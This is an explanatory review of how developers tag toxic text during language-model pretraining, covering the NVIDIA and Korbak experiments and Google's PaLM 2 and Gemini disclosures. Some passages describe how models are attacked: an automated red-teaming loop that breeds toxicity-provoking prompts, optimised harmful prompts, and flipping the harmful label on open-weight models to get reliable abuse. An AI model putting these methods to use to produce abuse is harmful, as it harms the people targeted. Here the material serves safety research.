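# Toxicity tags and safety annotations in the pretraining of large language models: what developers have used and reported

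## How harmful text is labelled during pretraining

Developers train large language models on very large collections of documents, most of them from the web. Some of those documents contain insults, threats, hate speech or advice on how to hurt people. Developers usually delete such documents before training, but a few have kept them and added a label, a *toxicity tag*, that marks a passage as harmful or harmless. The model then learns both kinds of text and the difference between them, so whoever runs it later can ask for the harmless kind. This method is called *conditional pretraining*. NVIDIA, Google and the developers of SafeLM, a small research model, have each publicly described a version of it.

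### Next-token training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer cuts every document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that this token would have been a little more probable. For a document x made of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training pushes down the quantity

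−log p(x) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

a sum with one term per token, large wherever the model gave the true next token a low probability.

This formula treats a recipe and a racist rant alike. If abuse often follows a certain kind of opening in the data, the model will learn to predict abuse there. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which imitates the mix of text it was given, and later stages, called *post-training*, turn it into an assistant. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues measured how much of two pretraining collections was toxic. They rated 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as toxic, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive forums. The figure for an open replica of the collection was 2.1%. They also had five models of the period write with no prompt, and each typically produced something toxic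 within 100 attempts.

### Scoring the text

Nobody can read hundreds of billions of tokens, so developers label text with a *toxicity classifier*, a smaller program that gives each passage a score. The early work mostly relied on Perspective API, a free online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Its scores range from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers pick a cut-off, often 0.5, and treat everything above it as toxic.

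Perspective became a standard tool for both cleaning training data and evaluating finished models. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering lead named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used it for these purposes. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 papers that filter training text with Perspective and 61 that evaluate language models with it, and argues that using the same tool for both hides its errors. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Developers can label text with any other classifier, but errors in its scores will carry over into the labels.

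### Remove, label or rewrite

A developer can remove a document that the classifier has flagged, so that it adds nothing to the sum above. Developers can also remove only part of a document. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that remove some content and redact other content, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens. A cautious filter can remove a lot of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models with no useful knowledge of biological weapons, and their stricter filter, a simple list of suspect terms, removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

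In rewriting, a second language model turns a harmful passage into one on the same subject that explains the harm, and developers train on the new text as they would on any other. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were and why people committed them. Rewriting is meant to preserve the facts, but the printed part of this example omits the place, the date and the number of victims.

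With labelling, the text stays word for word and the developer adds a label c. Training now minimises

−log p(x | c) = −Σ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

so that every prediction depends on the label as well as on the preceding tokens. At use, the operator puts the harmless label in front of the prompt and samples from p(x | c = harmless). The label may be a special token that occurs nowhere else. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, put one of two such tokens, meaning good and bad, before each sentence. It may also be plain English: "This is a non-toxic post" is one of the forms that Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, tried at NVIDIA.

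A made-up example shows what the label does. Ten sentences in a collection begin "Drivers like that are". Six of them end in "idiots" and four in "tired". A model that has learned these proportions exactly gives "idiots" a probability of 0.6. Now a classifier goes through the ten and catches five of the six insults. One of those five changes as follows:

- Unlabelled: Drivers like that are idiots.
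- Labelled: *harmful* Drivers like that are idiots.

All five sentences under the harmful label end in "idiots". Of the five under the harmless label, one does, because the classifier missed it. A model trained on the labelled text therefore gives "idiots" a probability of 1 after the harmful label and 0.2 after the harmless one. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write out the general relation:

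p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, c) · p(c | context),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Here it gives 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, the unlabelled figure again. The factor p(c | context) is an estimate, from the preceding words alone, of which kind of document this is. A few hostile words in a prompt can shift that estimate a long way. Setting the label by hand takes it out of the calculation.

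Training makes the model depend on the label only to the extent that the label improves prediction. In the example, adding the label lowers the average loss on the last word from 0.67 to 0.25 (in natural logarithms). Castillo and colleagues show that the best achievable loss falls by exactly the information that the label adds to the context. The model would not learn to depend on a label that only repeated information in the preceding words, so such a label would be useless for steering.

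Real systems differ slightly from the formula. Korbak and colleagues also train the model to predict the labels, which adds a term −log p(c) to the loss. SafeLM, built by Maini and colleagues, relies on predicting labels in this way. It uses a tag only for harmful text, inserted at scattered points within the passage. During generation, a search procedure drops the continuations after which the tag is most likely.

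### Measuring the result

Two common toxicity measures come from Gehman and colleagues, who collected about 100,000 sentence openings from web text to use as prompts. For each prompt, the tester samples 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scores them with Perspective. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores at least 0.5. If there were two prompts, with highest scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.6 and the toxicity probability 0.5. GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones, and a toxicity probability of 0.48 and 0.88 respectively.

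Both numbers describe the worst of many sampled continuations, and both rise with the number sampled, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out. If each continuation independently had a 3% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability over 25 continuations would be 53%, so a value near one half is compatible with a model whose output is rarely toxic.

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. It measures whether the model helps, not its tone, so a polite guide to credit card fraud would get a low score from Perspective but still count as a successful attack. A base model has not learned to answer requests, so Maini and colleagues turned their requests into unfinished sentences for it to complete. The rate also depends heavily on the attack, so results from plain requests are not comparable with results from optimised prompts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good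 Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to optimise 200 harmful prompts against a model trained on clean text, and the model gave harmful completions for 80% of them.

### Recognising harm and producing it

Deleting the five flagged sentences about drivers would leave five, including one insult the labelling missed, so a filtered model would also give "idiots" a probability of 0.2. In this idealised arithmetic, removal gives the same result as labelling does when the model is prompted for harmless text, but only labelling lets the model learn from the flagged sentences.

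Training on harmful text may teach a model to recognise it. Li and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters (the adjustable weights) on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, whose share ranged from zero to 25%. As the share grew, the models became steadily better at detecting toxic text. They also produced more of it: at 10%, the average toxicity of their continuations rose from 31 to 46 on a scale of 100. But they were easier to correct. Mildly shifting the models' internal activations away from the direction associated with toxicity lowered the score to 20, compared with 25 for the clean model under the same shift. None of these models were trained with labels, so the result supports keeping toxic text but doesn't show whether tagging it helps.

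Labelling text instead of filtering it also makes some classifier errors less harmful. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Perspective flags African-American English too often. A filter built on Perspective deletes the flagged writing, while a label keeps it in the data. The benefit is partial, because that writing is then labelled harmful and a model sampled under the harmless label will tend to avoid the dialect.

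The objection to labelling is that the model also learns to write the harmful text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) raise this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can then manipulate the label. In the example about drivers, the probability of "idiots" rose from 0.6 to 1 under the harmful label, which makes the labelled model a more reliable source of abuse than one trained with no precautions. A company that serves its model only through its own interface can prevent users from changing the label, but nobody can do so once the weights are public.

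Wang and colleagues propose keeping harmful tokens in the model's input but setting their loss to zero, so that the model is trained to predict the ordinary text that follows abuse but not the abuse itself. They continued training a one-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens, some 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. The model trained with the masked loss recognised toxicity better, and generated less of it, than one trained normally on the same documents.

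How well removing harmful text works may depend on the kind of harm. Removal worked well for O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But when they attacked a filtered model from the SafeLM project in a similar way, it was not consistently more resistant than an unfiltered one. They conjecture that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents and can be removed by deleting them, while a propensity such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime emerges anyway because it doesn't require precise knowledge. If they are right, labels are of little use against weapons expertise and are better suited to toxic language and compliance with harmful requests.

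In an early trial, labelling toxic text reduced toxic output only slightly. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 further pretraining on about 150,000 documents. When they marked documents as toxic or non-toxic and then prompted with the non-toxic label, toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.44. Training on non-toxic documents alone lowered it to 0.23. They added the labels after GPT-2's ordinary pretraining, whereas the 2023 experiments used labels from the start.

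### Three meanings of adoption

Saying that a company "uses" toxicity tags can mean that it trained a production model with them, that is, a model it offers to customers. Google's PaLM 2 is the usual example. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023), a post for the open-data group LAION, cited it within days of the model's announcement. Such a case is evidence that a large developer found the method practical, but it is weak evidence that the tags made the product safer, because a product combines many safety measures and outsiders see only their combined effect.

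In an experiment at NVIDIA, Prabhumoye and colleagues trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with and without labels, to compare them. Production models lack such a comparison, but the models in the experiment were far smaller than commercial ones of the time.

SafeLM is a research release from a team at Carnegie Mellon University, some of whom also held posts at the companies DatologyAI and Gray Swan AI. The team published the 1.7-billion-parameter model and much of its data, which allowed O'Brien and colleagues to run their own attacks on models from the project. The company affiliations are not evidence that either company trains its own models this way.

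## The 2023 experiments with toxicity scores, instructions and feedback tokens

In February 2023 two teams published experiments with labelled pretraining. Prabhumoye and colleagues worked at NVIDIA, and Korbak and colleagues mostly at the University of Sussex and New York University. Their models are tiny by today's standards, but the papers still matter because they contain the only early *matched comparisons* of toxicity labels in pretraining, meaning pairs of training runs that differ only in how the developers treated the harmful text.

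### NVIDIA's labelling procedure

Prabhumoye and colleagues took their text from a collection of 339 billion tokens. Most of it was web pages, and the rest included books, news, Wikipedia, scientific papers and computer code. They prepared it in five steps:

1. Cut the documents into samples of 2,000 tokens. The models read 2,048 tokens at a time, which leaves 48 for a label.
2. Send each sample to Perspective API for a toxicity score.
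3. If the score is 0.5 or more, put a toxic label in front of the sample with a probability of 90%.
4. If the score is below 0.1, put a harmless label in front with a probability of 90% or 50%, depending on the kind of label.
5. Leave everything else as it is.

The team scored samples rather than whole documents because a document's Perspective score can differ from the average score of its parts. One test document scored 0.09 as a whole but averaged 0.21 across 2,000-character pieces and 0.24 across 5,000-character pieces. A label based on the whole document could therefore be wrong for the part the model reads. The random step leaves some toxic and some harmless samples unlabeled so that the model also learns from both kinds of text without labels.

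They tried two kinds of label. *MEDA*, for meta-data, puts "toxicity: 0.5" in front of every labelled toxic sample, even one that Perspective scored at 0.8, and "toxicity: 0.1" in front of every labelled harmless one. *INST*, for instruction, uses an English sentence picked at random from a short list, such as "Instruction: Complete the following text in a respectable manner. Text:" for harmless samples. Harmless samples were labelled with a probability of 90% for INST and 50% for MEDA, a difference that matters for the results.

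Of 1,000 typical samples, about 41 have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, 346 score below 0.1 and 613 fall in between. The procedure labels about 37 of the 41 as toxic. Under INST, it also labels about 311 of the 346 as harmless and leaves about 651 samples unchanged. Under MEDA, it adds 173 harmless labels and leaves about 790 samples unchanged. Toxic samples make up 18% of one collection of books, but less than 1% of Wikipedia and of the code from GitHub.

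### Labels compared with a filter

The team trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each size on both 96 million and 150 million samples (about 192 and 300 billion tokens). In each of these four configurations, they trained one model on unchanged text, one with MEDA, one with INST and one on filtered text. For the filtered model, they replaced every sample that scored 0.5 or more with a clean one, so that all four models trained on the same amount of text. This is a stronger baseline than a filter that only shrinks the data. They later repeated the comparison, without MEDA, at 8.3 billion parameters.

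The researchers measured toxicity with the full prompt test of Gehman and colleagues. They tested the models trained with labels twice, once on the plain prompts and once with the harmless label in front of every prompt. The table gives the toxicity probabilities.

| Training text | Label in prompt | 357M parameters, 96M samples | 357M parameters, 150M samples | 1.3B parameters, 96M samples | 1.3B parameters, 150M samples | 8.3B parameters, 150M samples |
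|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | no | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Filtered | no | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| MEDA | no | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 | – |
| INST | no | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MEDA | yes | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | – |
| INST | yes | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

With the label in the prompt, INST lowered toxicity probability by an average of 61.3% across the four main configurations, and MEDA lowered it by 54%. The filter lowered it by 17%. Expected maximum toxicity fell less, by 29.3% with INST and 8% with the filter. Prabhumoye and colleagues concluded that telling a model about toxicity works better than hiding toxicity from it.

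The filter in this comparison removed only the most toxic 4% of the text, whereas the harmless INST label prompts the model for text like the cleanest third. In the smallest configuration, the team also tried stricter filters. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 removed about 8% of the samples and reduced toxicity probability by 31% instead of 18.5%. A cut-off of 0.35 reduced it by 37%, with no loss of benchmark accuracy. INST with its label achieved a 59% reduction in the same configuration, so the strictest filter roughly halved the gap. The team stopped there because they expected to run short of clean text to replace what was removed. A filter that matched the label would keep only text scoring below 0.1, and the experiment doesn't show how a model trained on that text would have done.

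On toxicity alone, INST's advantage over MEDA came from how often the model had seen the label, not from the wording. MEDA labelled 50% of the harmless samples and INST 90%. When the team raised MEDA's share to 90% in the smallest configuration, its bare number lowered toxicity probability by 59.9%, slightly more than INST's English sentence did. They kept the 50% version because the 90% version did worse on the remaining tests. Making the labels more precise, by giving Perspective's actual scores such as 0.01 or 0.67, shrank the reduction to 7%.

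On five standard benchmarks of language understanding, INST's average accuracy stayed within 1.3% of the ordinary model's in every configuration, sometimes above and sometimes below. However, the team ran these benchmarks without the label in the prompt, whereas the same model was 61% less likely to write something toxic when the prompt included it. A separate test of text generation, run with the label, showed no consistent harm.

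The same caution applies to their comparison with DExperts, a method that steers an ordinary model word by word as it generates text. DExperts lowered toxicity probability by 69.5% and benchmark accuracy by 15%, while a similar INST model lowered them by 63.5% and 1.3%. But the INST accuracy figure comes from the unlabelled mode, in which the model is hardly less toxic than an ordinary one.

Four further tests measured how well the models recognised offensive text after seeing 32 solved examples. INST gained 1.3% on average over the ordinary model, MEDA 1.4% and the filter 2.5%. The filter's larger gain counts against the argument that keeping harmful text in the data helps a model learn to recognise it. Li and colleagues later added much more toxic text and found that it did improve recognition. A result from Wang and colleagues also supports the argument, since a model they trained on only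 the harmless sentences of toxic Reddit threads became no better at recognising toxicity.

The NVIDIA tests were probably too hard for the models to give conclusive results. Random guessing would score 50 on the team's scale, and the models in the four main configurations all scored between 49 and 58. INST's gain of 1.3% is an average of one small loss and three small gains, and the tables give no measure of variation between training runs. At 8.3 billion parameters, with one run of each, the scores were better and the order was reversed, with 61.7 for INST, 61.0 for the filter and 54.7 for the ordinary model.

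### What happens without the label

The third and fourth rows of the table show that INST's effect depends heavily on having the label in front of the prompt. Without it, INST lowered toxicity probability by only 5 to 10% in the four main configurations, compared with 16 to 19% for the filter. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 13% for INST and 20% for the filter. Omitting the label removes about seven-eighths of INST's average gain. This is a minor problem for an operator who controls every prompt, but anyone who downloads such a model and runs it in the usual way would get a more toxic model than the filter would have produced.

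The middling toxicity scores of the unlabelled samples may explain this result, which is surprising because INST had already labelled most of the toxic samples. Only about 4 of the 651 samples it left unlabelled score 0.5 or more, so the unlabelled text is almost as free of flagged samples as the filtered text. But the unlabelled text also lacks most of the cleanest samples. About 613 of the 651 score between 0.1 and 0.5, and a 2,000-token sample with a score in that range can easily contain some abuse. A model that has learned to imitate the unlabelled text would therefore probably not produce especially polite text.

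Further runs give this explanation some support. The team varied the share of harmless samples that received the INST label, and averaging their figures over the four configurations gives the following reductions in toxicity probability:

| Harmless samples labelled | Label in prompt | No label in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 44% | 10% |
| 50% | 56% | 10% |
| 90% | 61% | 8% |

More labelling strengthens the label's effect but does not improve the unlabelled mode, which may get slightly worse. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

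The NVIDIA experiment also lacks a control. INST's label is plain English, so a model that never saw it in training might still write more politely after the words "This is a non-toxic post". Prabhumoye and colleagues did not report testing the ordinary model with those words in front of the prompt, so part of the 61% could come from prompting alone, without labelled training.

Two later studies suggest that the missing control would have accounted for part of the difference, but not all of it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes models trained with each document's web address in front of its text. Putting Wikipedia's address in front of the prompt made their output less toxic. It also reduced the toxicity of an ordinary model trained without addresses, but by a smaller amount.

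The other study comes from NVIDIA itself, and Prabhumoye is a co-author. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) labelled documents for quality instead of toxicity and trained models of 7.5 to 12 billion parameters. A judge model rated each document, and the developers put the rating in front of it, either as one of five grades from low to high or as a short written critique. They also gave the ordinary model the same prefixes at test time. In one experiment, the ordinary model averaged 46.8 on eight benchmarks with the grades and 49.6 with the critiques, while the model trained with critiques reached 55.7. A better choice of prompt therefore accounted for part of the gain, and training with the labels accounted for most of it. Without any prefix, the labelled model scored close to the ordinary one, as in the 2023 tables.

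### Five ways to use a toxicity score

Korbak and colleagues asked more broadly how best to use a score for every sentence in pretraining. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens, about as much as the scaling rules of the time recommended for that size. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as e-mail addresses and telephone numbers, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. The toxicity scores came from Detoxify, an open classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic.

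For each task they compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Below, R is the score of a sentence. For toxicity, this is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic.

- *Filtering* drops documents whose average score is too low and repeats the remaining ones until the token budget is used up.
- *Conditional training* puts a "good" or "bad" token in front of every sentence, or every line of code, and otherwise trains as usual.
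- *Unlikelihood training* treats good sentences as usual, but for each token of a bad sentence it maximises log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to that token. The model learns to avoid the tokens.
- *Reward-weighted regression* multiplies the training signal from each sentence by exp(R/β), where β is a constant, so that the model learns less from bad sentences.
- *Advantage-weighted regression* does the same with R − V in place of R, where V is the model's own running estimate of the score.

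Korbak and colleagues labelled text much more finely than NVIDIA, with one token per sentence instead of one label per 2,000 tokens. They found that this worked substantially better than one token per document. Their cut-off was also far stricter. A sentence got the good token only if Detoxify estimated its probability of being toxic at below about 0.0006, so a great deal of harmless text also got the bad token. They left 1% of sentences without a token, for much the same reason as NVIDIA. When generating text, they started the model with the good token and blocked it from producing the bad one.

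To measure toxicity, they had each model write 4,096 passages of up to 128 tokens without a prompt, and averaged the Detoxify scores. The average was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction by a factor of about 13. This can't be compared with NVIDIA's 61%, because NVIDIA measured the most toxic of 25 continuations of a web sentence and used a different classifier. Each study also used a single classifier both to label the training text and to score the models' output, so it is unclear how valid the scores are.

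The missing control is less of a problem in Korbak's design. Its tokens are arbitrary symbols that occur nowhere else, so ordinary training would not lead a model to write more politely after one. Any effect of the good token must come from training on the labelled text.

Less toxic output is easy to get from a model that writes nonsense, so the team also measured how far each model had moved away from a capable one. They drew N = 4,096 passages x₁, …, x_N from GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model, and computed

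(1/N) Σ log [p_GPT-3(xᵢ) / p_model(xᵢ)].

The figure estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is low when the small model assigns GPT-3's text about the same probability as GPT-3 does. On the toxicity task, conditional training produced the least toxic text of the five methods and had the smallest divergence from GPT-3. On the other two tasks, no other method beat it on both measures. Filtering was a strong second and did better than conditional training at producing well-formed code, but it moved the model furthest from GPT-3 on the personal information and code tasks.

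Reward-weighted regression did poorly because its formula still gives toxic sentences substantial weight in training. For toxicity the team set β to 1, so a sentence that is certainly harmless has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and one that is certainly toxic has a weight of exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. Advantage-weighted regression was not much better.

Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity considerably, but the model then did very badly at predicting the last word of a passage, a standard test on which conditional training slightly beat ordinary training. Wang and colleagues found a similar but milder problem in 2025. When they applied the unlikelihood formula to toxic tokens, their model became worse at predicting harmless Reddit text than one trained on the toxic text in the normal way. Penalizing a model for predicting rude words seems to make it worse at predicting the informal language around them.

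The team also fine-tuned the toxicity models on eight language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary training averaged 72.1, conditional training 71.4 and filtering 71.0, each with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 0.7 points. Unlikelihood training averaged 68.8 and reward-weighted regression 58.2. Labelling the text, as conditional training does, therefore lowered scores little or not at all. In the code experiments, all the alternatives solved fewer programming problems than ordinary training, and only filtering caught up when the model had 100 attempts.

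### Labels from the start or at the end

Developers usually train a model on everything first and correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with using their five methods from the start, Korbak and colleagues took their ordinary models after 50% and 90% of the training tokens. They then continued training with each method on the remaining 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. Every model therefore saw the same 3.3 billion tokens in the same order.

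Models trained with labels from the start scored best on all three tasks, by a large margin on toxicity. For personal information, the final scores (lower is better) were 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 for the best model that got feedback in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth. This is consistent with an early trial by Gehman and colleagues, who added toxicity tokens to an already trained GPT-2 and saw little effect.

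Korbak and colleagues take the result as a sign that learning good behaviour from the outset is easier than unlearning bad behaviour. That may be true, but the runs that started earlier also had more labelled text to learn from (3.3 billion tokens, against 1.6 billion or 330 million), so this comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. The models that started later also had to learn two tokens they had never seen, and for about the first 100 million tokens both their behaviour and their general ability got worse. That is nearly a third of the training when the budget is 330 million tokens.

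However, even the shorter fine-tuning run, at 10% of all training, was many times longer than usual. By the team's count, fine-tuning normally made up between 0.1% and 1.6% of training. A fine-tuning run of realistic length on labelled text would presumably have done even worse.

The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning, the method companies rely on to turn large models into assistants, in which the model writes text and learns from the scores it gets. The team tried it, but could not make it work as well as their other methods and dropped it. They showed that labelled pretraining beats late training on labelled or filtered text, but not that it beats reinforcement learning.

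### Attacks by an automated adversary

Text generated without a prompt shows a model's usual behaviour, but some users will search for prompts that produce abuse. Korbak and colleagues simulated such a user with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The procedure, known as red-teaming, began with a pool of prompts already known to provoke toxic text. The target model wrote 512 continuations of each prompt, and their average toxicity became the prompt's score, u. The program then drew four prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(u/0.1), which strongly favours high-scoring prompts. It showed the four to InstructGPT, asked for more unfinished sentences likely to end offensively, and added the new prompts to the pool. After ten rounds, the pool had adapted to the weaknesses of that particular model.

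After ten rounds of attack, the average toxicity of the labelled model's responses was up to ten times lower than that of the ordinary model's. The best prompt against the ordinary model, a string of insults, had an average score of 0.96, while the best against the labelled model reached 0.16. Models trained with the labels only in fine-tuning were more vulnerable to attack than the one trained with them from the start. For personal information, it took ten rounds to bring the labelled model to the level that a fine-tuned one reached after a single round.

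None of the models was safe from attack. The scores rose with every round and showed no sign of levelling off, so an adversary with more rounds would have got further. The model with unlikelihood training was the most resistant on toxicity, where the best attack against it scored 0.008, but that model could hardly finish a passage correctly.

The test also favoured labelling, because the program put the good token in front of every attack and blocked the bad one, so the adversary could change only the words of the prompt. Neither paper gives figures for the harmful label, although Korbak and colleagues have said that their models tend to write toxic text after the bad token.

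### What models of this size can show

Developers often use small models to choose the training data for large ones, and later research gives some idea of how reliable this is. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of pretraining text and found that ranking them with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two collections would be better at one billion parameters in about 80% of cases. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changing the training data generally shifts the predictions of a 57-million-parameter model in the same way as those of a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model used 175 times less computing power. By these standards, Korbak's models were large enough to be informative about somewhat larger ones. But both studies measured general ability, and neither examined toxic output or labels.

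*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that minor changes to settings such as the learning rate can reverse which of two training datasets performs better, because each dataset has its own best settings. Experimenters who use identical settings throughout to be fair may therefore favour one dataset by accident. Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for every method and task, while Prabhumoye and colleagues list a single group of settings for each model size. Their main result is probably safe from this problem, since INST with its label beat the filter by about 40 points in every configuration. The differences of one or two per cent in benchmark accuracy and bias detection could be due to the choice of settings, so they are not a sound basis for an argument.

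In NVIDIA's experiments, INST with its label reduced toxicity more as models grew, by about 60% at 357 million parameters, 63% at 1.3 billion and 69.5% at 8.3 billion. Filtering reduced it by 16 to 20% at all three sizes. In a 12-billion-parameter model already trained on 18 trillion tokens, the quality labels of Cui and colleagues improved results on three of four mathematics and programming benchmarks and worsened them on the fourth. These results give no sign that larger models stop responding to labels, but the largest test of toxicity labels was a single run at 8.3 billion parameters.

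In the 2023 experiments, both teams used only base models and tested whether their text was rude, leaked personal details or broke a style rule. They did not test whether a model would help with fraud or violence if someone asked politely. Neither team post-trained its models into assistants and then measured toxicity again, so the experiments do not show how the labels would affect an assistant's behaviour. Post-training reduces toxic language by itself, and the labels might reduce it further or might become redundant.

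## What Google has disclosed about tagging in PaLM 2 and Gemini

Three months after the NVIDIA and Sussex papers, Google announced PaLM 2, a commercial model with control tokens for toxicity. It later named "conditional pre-training" among the safety measures for Gemini, its next model family. This evidence comes from commercial products rather than small research models, but it is Google's own account, and for Gemini, Google discloses little more than the name of the method.

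### PaLM 2's control tokens

Google presented PaLM 2 in May 2023. According to Synced's *Google’s PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family’s Research Advances*, a press summary from the same month, the model includes control tokens for controlling toxicity while it generates text. Synced adds that Google's experiments confirmed this ability "with no additional overhead".

A control token adds less computation during generation than methods that intervene at that stage, because it only makes the prompt slightly longer. DExperts, the word-by-word method in NVIDIA's comparison, runs extra models next to the main one, and SafeLM's search procedure compares several continuations. The extra computation for control tokens comes earlier, when the developer scores the training text.

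Google's product page for PaLM 2 advertises "built-in control over toxic generation" and better classification of toxic text in many languages, but gives no figures for either. It does not connect the better classification with the toxicity tokens. PaLM 2 also trained on much more non-English text than the original PaLM, which alone could explain the multilingual improvement.

Synced reports that Google also inserted "canaries" into PaLM 2's training data. These are unusual strings used to study how much the model memorises in different languages, not to steer it.

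The tokens' effect on Google's products depends on whether those products put the harmless token in front of each prompt, since NVIDIA's labels did little when the prompt lacked them. Neither Google's page nor Synced's article covers whether products using PaLM 2 do this. Google's page mentions safety tests in dialogue, classification, translation and question answering, but reports no results.

### "Conditional pre-training" in Gemini 2.5

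Google's safety documentation for Gemini was in dispute in the spring of 2025. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety evaluations. It later published a six-page *model card*, a short document on how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found the card's safety information "meager" and that Google promised a fuller technical report.

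That report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), appeared in June. By then Google's newest models were behind AI Overviews, the summaries in its search engine, which had more than 1.5 billion monthly users. In a section on training for safety, Google writes that it uses "data filtering and conditional pre-training", together with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning. It promises to explain these approaches, and a list of four items follows:

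- *Dataset filtering.* Google applies safety filtering to the pretraining data "for our strictest policies".
- *Pre-training monitoring.* A test introduced with Gemini 2.0 measures how well Google can steer the model towards different viewpoints and values, which helps with alignment in post-training.
- *Supervised fine-tuning.* Google collects prompts that provoke bad answers, revises the answers with automated recipes and human help, and trains on the result. Bad answers include needless refusals as well as harmful text.
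- *Reinforcement learning.* The model's answers earn scores from a program trained on human preferences and from another model that grades them against a written rubric.

The list omits conditional pretraining and instead includes monitoring, a way to measure a model rather than train it. The explanation therefore leaves out which text Google labels, what the labels mean, and whether a label is present when someone uses the finished model.

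Toxicity is a reasonable guess for what the tags mark. Google names the method in a section on safety, alongside the removal of harmful text, and PaLM 2 had toxicity tokens two years earlier. The filter's limited scope also supports this guess. Gemini's safety policies cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts the consensus. If Google filters the pretraining data only for the strictest of these, much milder harmful text must remain, and labels could mark it.

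But the term also covers labels unrelated to harm, such as web addresses and quality grades. Google may also label text by source or point of view, since the monitoring test measures steerability. That would be a natural way to check such labels, but it would be just as natural to run the test on a model trained without any. Citing Gemini 2.5 as a case of toxicity tagging therefore requires an inference beyond what Google wrote in this report.

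Outsiders cannot check the inference by looking for control tokens in Gemini's vocabulary or trying them on the base model, because Google keeps Gemini's weights private, unlike those of its open family, Gemma. Google also discloses little about other aspects of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on openness, gives the company zero for disclosing which of its products' usage data went into training.

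### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists conditional pretraining among the model's safety mitigations, between dataset filtering and supervised fine-tuning, again without explanation. A separate passage on data processing covers the removal of duplicates, safety filtering and quality filtering, but does not mention labelling.

Google states in the card that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. So if the card's list is accurate, Google chose conditional pretraining again for a new model, and the term is not just left over from Gemini 2.5.

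The cards for later models in the series are mostly short and link to older cards for anything that has not changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), from February, has no list of mitigations and links to the Gemini 3 Pro card instead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), from May, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, both link to the 3.1 Pro card. (Flash is the name of Google's smaller and cheaper models.) The July card adds that Google strengthened its safeguards against misuse for weapons and hacking. The links eventually lead to the list of mitigations that includes conditional pretraining.

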